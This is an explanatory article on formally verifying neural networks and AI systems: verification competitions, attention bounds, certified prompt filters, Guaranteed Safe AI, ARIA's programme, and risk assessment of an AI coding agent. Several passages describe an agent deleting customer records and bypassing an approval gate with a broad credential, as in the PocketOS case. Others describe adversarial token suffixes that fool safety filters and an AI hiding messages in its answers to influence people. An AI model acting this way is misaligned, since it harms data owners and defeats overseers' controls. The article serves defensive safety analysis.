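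VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Each of its 18 properties states that certain small changes to one photograph do not alter the label. Some properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes across the whole image. GPT-3 has about 1,300 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 4,900 times as many. Mistral's Large 4 has about 7,000 times as many (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

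Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size of VGG-16, and the vision transformers are smaller still. The transformer set was made hard on purpose, by removing images that a simple method could certify. The number of units that can switch between active and inactive within the set of inputs matters more than size, because a verifier may have to split those units. For one set of questions in the competition, existing networks were rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more units that can switch, and the same properties became harder to prove.

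### Memory

Verifiers usually run on graphics processors, whose memory is limited. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two of them. In their more accurate method, each processor stores half of every weight matrix, and the two assemble a layer's full matrix only while they are working on that layer. This does not change the bounds, even in the last bit. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent for wide networks and plain CROWN bounds.

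With branch and bound, the method saved no memory, because the adjustable slopes α took up far more space than the weights. For one digit-recognition network, the weights take up about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. The verifier needs a separate slope for every unit in every case it is bounding at the time. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin raised the number of cases per batch from 512 to 4,096, peak memory rose from 212 to 1,537 megabytes. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among processors. They have not yet tried more than two processors.

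### What NP-completeness implies

The number of cases can double with every unit, and more memory would not remove this difficulty. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, this result applies to the search for a counterexample. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but finding one is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic.

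A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A small network can express the same question. Let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and turn the example clause into the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2).$$

This unit outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false and $x_3$ is true, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. For the other seven combinations it outputs 0. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so that $y_1 = 1$ when every clause holds. A second output excludes values between 0 and 1:

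$$y_2 = \sum_i \left(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\right).$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1, and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A verifier that always answered such questions quickly would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, quickly.

No known algorithm does this in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such algorithm exists. But this limit concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools answered all 100 correctly. A fast verifier can also be sound despite NP-completeness, as long as it may return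 "unknown".

Until recently, many computer scientists believed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published a refutation of its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

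Some lower bounds on the number of steps every complete verifier needs were proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, so they are no longer supported. Their conclusions could still be true, but someone would have to prove them another way. The NP-completeness proof does not use the hypothesis, so it is still valid, and P versus NP is still open.

The refutation doesn't make verification fast either. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for instance, would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, steps. Using a 3-SAT algorithm on a network also requires translating the network's arithmetic into logic bit by bit, which adds a great many variables and could cancel out the gain.

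### Undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Later theorems extend this to almost any question about what programs do, but they do not rule out verifying a particular AI model.

The undecidability theorems concern programs with unlimited memory and running time, so they don't apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited length, which always finishes after a known number of steps. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. In principle, a computer could run the network on every one of them and check each output, so the question is decidable, but this would take far too much computation to do in practice.

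An agent that can run forever and write to unlimited storage is closer to the programs in Turing's theorem. Capping its steps and storage makes questions about it decidable, but no easier to answer.

### Depth and attention

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. But Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. One reason is depth, since the bounds get looser with each layer.

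Another reason is attention. GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and its attention layers let each token draw on information from others. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, the network computes a score from two vectors of length $d$, a query $Q_i$ and a key $K_j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights $s_{ij}$, and the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of further vectors $V_j$:

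$$a_{ij} = \frac{Q_i \cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j s_{ij} V_j.$$

The queries and keys both depend on the input, so the score multiplies one uncertain number by another. Simple bounds on such a product are loose. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $x \times x$ is between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent can only bound the product between −1 and 1.

Softmax causes a similar problem, because its weights always add up to 1 and separate bounds on each weight don't capture this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges can't certify this, because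 they allow the first two weights to both be 0.5.

Their method keeps track of these relationships, but its precision still falls quickly from one layer to the next. In GPT-2's first layer, they could certify which token gets the most attention in 70.2 per cent of cases, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.7 per cent. In the second layer, they certified 47.9 per cent, against an upper limit of 78.1 per cent. In the second layer of a larger GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1 per cent, against a limit of 90.9 per cent, and each input took about 45 minutes. These second-layer tests used inputs only eight tokens long.

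### Rounding and software errors

Many verification algorithms, like Reluplex, assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can make the same network give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or when the software adds numbers in a different order. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 therefore checked every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They put a counterexample in a separate category if its output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these borderline cases might come out differently on another system.

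Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winner reported 123. The designers had excluded images with known counterexamples, so that set is a poor test for unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten faulty answers in other sets. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

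### What people have certified about text

A small change to an image shifts its pixel values slightly, whereas replacing a word in a text always swaps one discrete token for another. The possible combinations also multiply. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, the sentence has $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions.

Researchers avoid checking the variants one by one by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. They enclose the embeddings of all the variants in a continuous region and try to prove that the correct label scores higher than every other label throughout that region. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), an early method, POPQORN, did this for recurrent networks, an older design for text, and a later one, DeepT, did it for transformers.

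VNN-COMP includes two sentence classifiers. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box. Rephrasings that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The box also includes points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may correspond to nothing that anyone could type. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and not the much larger language model that computes the embeddings.

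Zhang, Huang and colleagues went further and certified, for 20 of 50 inputs, that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when each number in the input's embeddings shifts by up to 0.002. The count rises to 45 if only the 20 leading candidates are considered. This is weaker than a theorem in two ways. First, the method needs a limit on the error of its approximations. For these results they estimated that error from samples and doubled it as a safety margin, but a proof would require a guaranteed limit. They searched for counterexamples and found none. Second, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificate doesn't cover any change of wording.

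Ladner and Althoff studied changes of wording, one layer at a time. They examined the simpler, more interpretable networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model. They sought to prove that every number in the imitation's output stays within a limit $\delta$ of the original's, for every internal state in a region around a sentence's variants. They proved such limits for every layer of GPT-2, but both the limits and the errors found by attacks grew in later layers. Retraining one imitation to make it easier to verify cut its limit by about 90 per cent.

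They hope to link these proofs into one for the whole model by showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region already covered for the next. The regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in one layer. Even a better verifier could not prove robustness for every sentence, because for some sentences the property is false. GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the variants in which a single word is replaced by a synonym.

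### Filters and samples

Researchers can certify a defence around a language model without analysing the model's weights. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) use a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Attackers can often fool a filter by adding a string of odd tokens to a harmful prompt. The method therefore erases tokens from the prompt in various combinations, runs the filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

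Suppose the invented company puts such a filter in front of its coding agent, and the filter flags the request "delete every customer record". If the method erases up to 20 tokens from the end, it will also block that request with any 20 tokens added after it, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. This guarantee follows from the procedure and holds for a filter of any size. It doesn't cover a rephrased request, one the filter misses in its original form, or an agent that deletes records in response to a harmless request.

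The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. Additions at the end require only 21 checks. If the attacker can insert up to five tokens anywhere, and the resulting prompt is 50 tokens long, there are about 2.4 million versions to check. Ladner and Althoff cite this work as evidence that certified defences scale poorly.

Statistical certificates avoid this growth by not covering every prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, define a distribution of prompts, for example by putting random prefixes before questions that differ only in the group of people they mention. They sample from it and calculate limits on the probability that the model's answers are unbiased. If 50 samples out of 50 were unbiased, the probability would be at least 94 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size,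 but the guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from that distribution, and an attacker can choose others.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers use no information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such information makes proofs shorter. They trained very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest number in a short list. They then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible lists.

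In the main example, the model's input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. The shorter proofs rely on an explanation that people worked out from the weights: the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can check separately that larger numbers get more attention and that the copying works, then calculate how much the other numbers could interfere in the worst case. This takes far fewer steps than running the model on every list.

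Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, but the loss was smaller when the explanation was more faithful to the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations, since a vague or mistaken one gives a poor guarantee.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". The weights contain small, patternless irregularities that the explanation doesn't describe. A proof has to assume that all of them push the output in the worst direction, and these worst-case errors build up from one step to the next. This happened in a model with one layer, and large language models have dozens. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

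*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu et al., 2024) applies the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learn another small task, combining elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. For 45 per cent of the networks, the explanation led to a proof of at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

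## Can safety itself be specified and proved?

The proofs about language models so far concern narrow properties, such as whether the next token stays the same when the input shifts slightly. A company with a coding agent cares about what happens to its database. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove things of that kind without analysing the model's weights. The AI system proposes an action, and separate machinery checks the action before it takes effect. The machinery has three parts:

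- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The invented company might specify that no customer record is ever permanently lost. Nobody can check this from the text of a command alone, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the database, the state of the backups and what staff do next. The world model has to describe all of these.

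Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
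| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: ad hoc or standard tests | 3–5: randomised tests and automated attacks; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

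They consider only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. One system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of its users.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building such checks into hardware. Processors would run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Drones and laboratory machines would check a formal rule before every action. The paper's central argument is that finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, since even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem. This is correct, but an AI can still prove that a system meets a badly chosen specification.

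Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the powerful systems in use to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and then people or other AI systems would rewrite them as code and prove them correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a program extracted an addition algorithm from a network, rewrote it in Python and proved that it works for all numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that this approach will extend far. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that hand-built software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best.

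### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

An engineer can use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of deleted rows. But an agent that must not delete rows could still overwrite every customer's email address with a blank. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers can also try to learn a specification from human judgements. However, many different specifications usually fit the same judgements, even with unlimited data, and the learned one is often a network that nobody can interpret.

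Galois' *Formal methods + AI* calls defining specifications perhaps the hardest part of verifying machine learning, because people use machine learning for tasks they can't define well.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that engineers can list the states a particular system must never enter, without needing a general definition of harm. For an electricity grid, these might be voltages outside a certain range. Ammann considers grids and supply chains good candidates for this approach, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

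That is a good answer for grids, but it excludes much of what people use general-purpose models for. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility and about dangerous AI when discussing importance. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up, and that a secure power grid or water supply would limit the damage from any AI system, verified or not. This is a good reason to do the work, but protecting infrastructure from AI does not prove that the general-purpose model itself is safe.

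Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some definition of what the system should do. But those approaches can tolerate a vaguer definition, because a human reviewer can judge borderline cases as they come up. A proof requires a definition that settles those cases in advance.

### A proof about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can apply only to simplified and uncertain descriptions of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

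Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be imprecise and still true. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The verifier needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't.

Like bounds from interval arithmetic, a world model can be sound but too loose to prove anything useful. A world model in which any command might wipe the disk would be sound, but the verifier would reject every command. An engineer can prove that the bounds on a neural network are sound because the network is a known formula, but no one has a complete formula for a company and its suppliers, so the evidence that a world model is sound has to come from observation.

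Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps. The probability that it meets the specification in reality is then at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

If the company's agent sends 1,000 commands a day, $n$ is 365,000 after a year. With an error probability of one in a million per command, the guarantee is only about 69 per cent. Reducing the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000 per year would require an error probability of about 1 in 3.65 billion per command. The real system may do much better than this, because most errors in the model would not cause a loss, but the proof doesn't show how much better. The proof also can't supply a value for $\varepsilon$.

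Software can monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup controller when it finds them. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still recover the system after the next step or two. Monitoring would be useful even if the guarantee were real, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring tests that model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring helps only if the error shows up before the damage is permanent. In the PocketOS case, a monitor that detected the missing data would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

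Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the AI's knowledge could be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit. A verifier also has to cover every action the system might take, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works.

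### People and biology

People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case, without assigning probabilities.

For the company, this means assuming that staff might approve any deletion, so the approval gate can't guarantee that no record is permanently lost. Backups that nobody can erase for 30 days would guarantee that records remain recoverable for that long, whatever staff approve. So the method can lead to a better design, but only when some design makes people's choices irrelevant. No such design exists for a model that gives advice, because advice affects the world through people's choices.

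An AI might also influence people through hidden messages in its answers. Ammann's solution is to require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by choosing whether to answer. This doesn't suit a coding agent, because most programming tasks have many correct solutions. Ammann suggests instead limiting how much information the choice between solutions can carry. One commenter proposed limiting the total number of bits each person receives from an AI, but admitted that nobody knows what limit would be safe.

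In biology, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people wouldn't require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check that none of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. The check would be cautious enough to block some useful gene therapies too. But it would cover only infection, and a sequence could do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

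In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark always meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe and to list the permitted ones. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside that list. This is much easier to specify than safety, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only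 through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

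ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this had proved wrong. A gatekeeper can't control a model that someone runs without it. In a revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, now programme director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

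The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let many AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. In 2026, ARIA invited some teams to build verified security-critical components and others to attack such components. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

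For one of its earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and began working with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can control a frontier model. ARIA changed its plan because of the pace of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work.

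### Proving the software around the model

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system even when they can't specify the AI component inside it. The company's approval gate is a simple case. For each deletion command $c$, the gate keeps a count $k(c)$ of unused approval tokens, which starts at 0. It follows two rules:

1. When a member of staff approves $c$, the gate adds 1 to $k(c)$.
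2. When the agent requests $c$, the gate blocks it if $k(c) = 0$. Otherwise it subtracts 1 and sends $c$ to the database.

Let $A(c)$ be the number of approvals so far and $R(c)$ the number of times the command has run. The theorem is that $R(c) \le A(c)$ at all times, so no deletion runs without its own approval.

At the start, all three numbers are 0, so $k(c) = A(c) - R(c)$. An approval adds 1 to both $k(c)$ and $A(c)$, a run subtracts 1 from $k(c)$ and adds 1 to $R(c)$, and a blocked request changes nothing, so the equation always holds. Since the gate keeps $k(c)$ from falling below 0, $R(c)$ can never exceed $A(c)$.

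This proof covers every possible sequence of requests. It doesn't involve the language model, so it isn't affected by limits on the size of network that verifiers can handle. The company would also have to prove that the gate's code follows the two rules, even when requests arrive at the same moment. If the gate reads $k(c) = 1$ for two copies of a request before subtracting 1 for either, a single approval could allow two deletions.

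The theorem still leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only the commands that the specification counts as deletions. Overwriting a record with blanks destroys data without deleting a row. The company could require approval for everything except a short list of read-only commands, but in some databases even a read can call a stored function that deletes rows.
- It doesn't cover changes in the data between approval and deletion. "Delete customers inactive for two years" might match 12 records when someone approves it, and 12,000 an hour later if a faulty import has reset the dates.
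- It covers only commands that go through the gate. An agent that found another way in, as the PocketOS agent did, could bypass it.
- It doesn't cover whether approving the deletion was a good idea.

More engineering can close some of these gaps. For example, the gate could be the only program with the database password, and the company could check that the agent can't reach any other credentials. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output wouldn't help here, because they don't show that the model is safe.

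Harm to other systems is harder to rule out. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that programmers can prove that their own software behaves as specified, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The requests that trigger the bug might look normal, and a proof would need a description of every other system the software might affect.

### The record of verified software

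Proofs about ordinary software have worked in practice. In 2009, seL4 became the first formally verified general-purpose operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified components, including seL4, on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

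Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that formal verification is uncommon in industry, even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

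### When AI writes the proofs

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. Engineers write machine-checked proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, where a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. This is how people could trust the AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis so quickly.

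Software companies already use the same tools. Lean (2026) lists a verified component in an Amazon data-privacy service that runs more than twice as fast as an unverified alternative at one of its main tasks. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library in the form its engineers write it, and one member of the team said they are verifying code faster than they can write it. The proofs can adapt when engineers optimise the code for new hardware.

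AI has also made some kinds of proof much faster. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI translated a body of work from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translation was correct, 350 times faster than people could have verified it by hand. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, expects that verification will stop being an extra burden once AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software.

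In several of these projects, the specification was easy to write. A translation should mean the same as the original, so one general rule covers every file. The engineer behind a verified logic solver at Tweag (2026) chose that project partly because it had a fairly clear specification.

Even a clear specification can be weaker than it looks. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* presents a theorem about an AI-written Lean version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. For any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, compressing it and then decompressing the result returns the original. This theorem would also be true of a program that simply returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover decompressing a file that an attacker has made by hand.

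Good specifications can still catch errors that tests miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* examines real bugs in published software that the projects' own tests didn't detect. In each case, a formal specification distinguished the faulty code from the corrected version. On some other tasks, AI-written code passed the tests, but no tool could prove it correct within the time and computing budget. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that much of the work in Lean involves choosing definitions, analysing requirements and reorganising code rather than proving individual theorems.

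Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose and criticise specifications too, and to find cases where two candidates give different answers. An AI could detect, for instance, that one version of the company's rule allows an agent to blank out email addresses and another doesn't. But if the same AI also chose between the versions, a checker would accept its proof even if it had chosen the wrong version. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them to find omissions.

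In the revised plan for ARIA, Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. An AI could write the company's gate and prove that no deletion runs without approval, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether blanking out an email address counts as a deletion.

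## How does a probabilistic risk assessment put a number on harm from AI?

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a harm will occur, such as the company losing customer records. It combines the possibilities that staff approve the wrong deletion, that the agent finds another way in, and that the backups fail. The proof about the approval gate doesn't cover these possibilities.

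Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario $s_i$ has a likelihood $p_i$ and a consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the complete list:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}.$$

A list preserves differences that an average would hide. A short outage every week and the loss of the whole database once a century might cost a company the same per year on average, but the company might survive only the outages.

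### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and attempts something destructive in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 times a year. The gate fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and the backups fail to restore the data 1 time in 20.

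| What happens | Calculation | Times per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks the attempt | 10 × 0.99 | 9.9 | none |
| Gate fails, backups work | 10 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.095 | outage while staff restore the data |
| Gate fails, backups fail | 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.005 | permanent loss |

The company should expect 0.005 permanent losses a year, or one every 200 years.

The gate's failure rate needs its own estimate, and this is where a fault tree helps. It works backwards from a failure to its possible causes and joins them with "and" or "or". Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the example, a destructive command could get past the gate in three ways:

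- Staff approve it by mistake (5 in 1,000 attempts).
- The agent finds a credential that reaches the database without going through the gate (4.5 in 1,000).
- The gate's code has a fault (0.5 in 1,000).

Any one of these causes is enough to produce the failure, so the tree joins them with "or". Because the causes are rare, the analyst can add their probabilities, which gives 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. Proving the gate's code correct removes only the last cause, so the failure rate falls from 10 to 9.5 in 1,000.

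### Barriers that fail together

The event tree multiplied 1 in 100 by 1 in 20. This is correct only if the backups are no more likely to fail when the gate has failed. The general formula uses a conditional probability:

$$\text{losses per year} = 10 \times P(\text{gate fails}) \times P(\text{backups fail} \mid \text{gate fails}).$$

Suppose the credential that gets the agent around the gate is as broad as the one in the PocketOS case, and also lets it delete the backups. Of every 10 gate failures, 4.5 would then destroy the backups too, and the backups would fail in 1 in 20 of the other 5.5. That is about 48 per cent, or roughly half. The estimate becomes

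$$10 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.05$$

losses a year, or one every 20 years. The risk is ten times higher, although the gate fails no more often than before. Routine tests of the backups wouldn't reveal the problem, because in the absence of an attack they would still fail about 1 time in 20.

Reactor engineers argued about the same mistake in the late 1960s, when they were estimating how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it needed to. Wellock reports that General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. Epler's figure allowed for common causes, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect that disables several redundant parts at once. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays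 at a West German reactor. Multiplying probabilities easily produces tiny numbers. If five parts each fail 1 time in 1,000, and fail independently, all five will fail together 1 time in 1,000 trillion, but that figure is meaningless if they share a defect that can disable them all.

This is why extra copies of a barrier may add little protection. General Electric also wanted regulators to rely more on redundant emergency cooling and less on the containment building around the reactor. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), replied that this overlooked the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". In the example, a third backup under the same account would add almost no protection against a stolen credential, much less than a single backup that the agent's credentials can't reach.

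A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes shared causes explicit. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow runs from a cause to something that depends on it. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. Here, a node for "the agent has a powerful credential" would have arrows to both the gate and the backups. The network can also be used to reason from an effect back to its causes. If the company permanently lost data, the probability that the agent had a powerful credential would be 4.5 out of 4.775, or 94 per cent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set and measure thresholds for the risk of AI-assisted cyber attacks, with test results from AI models as some of the inputs.

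### Uncertainty and tolerable levels

Inputs such as the agent's rate of destructive attempts, 1 in 1,000 tasks, are estimates, so analysts give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the final estimate.

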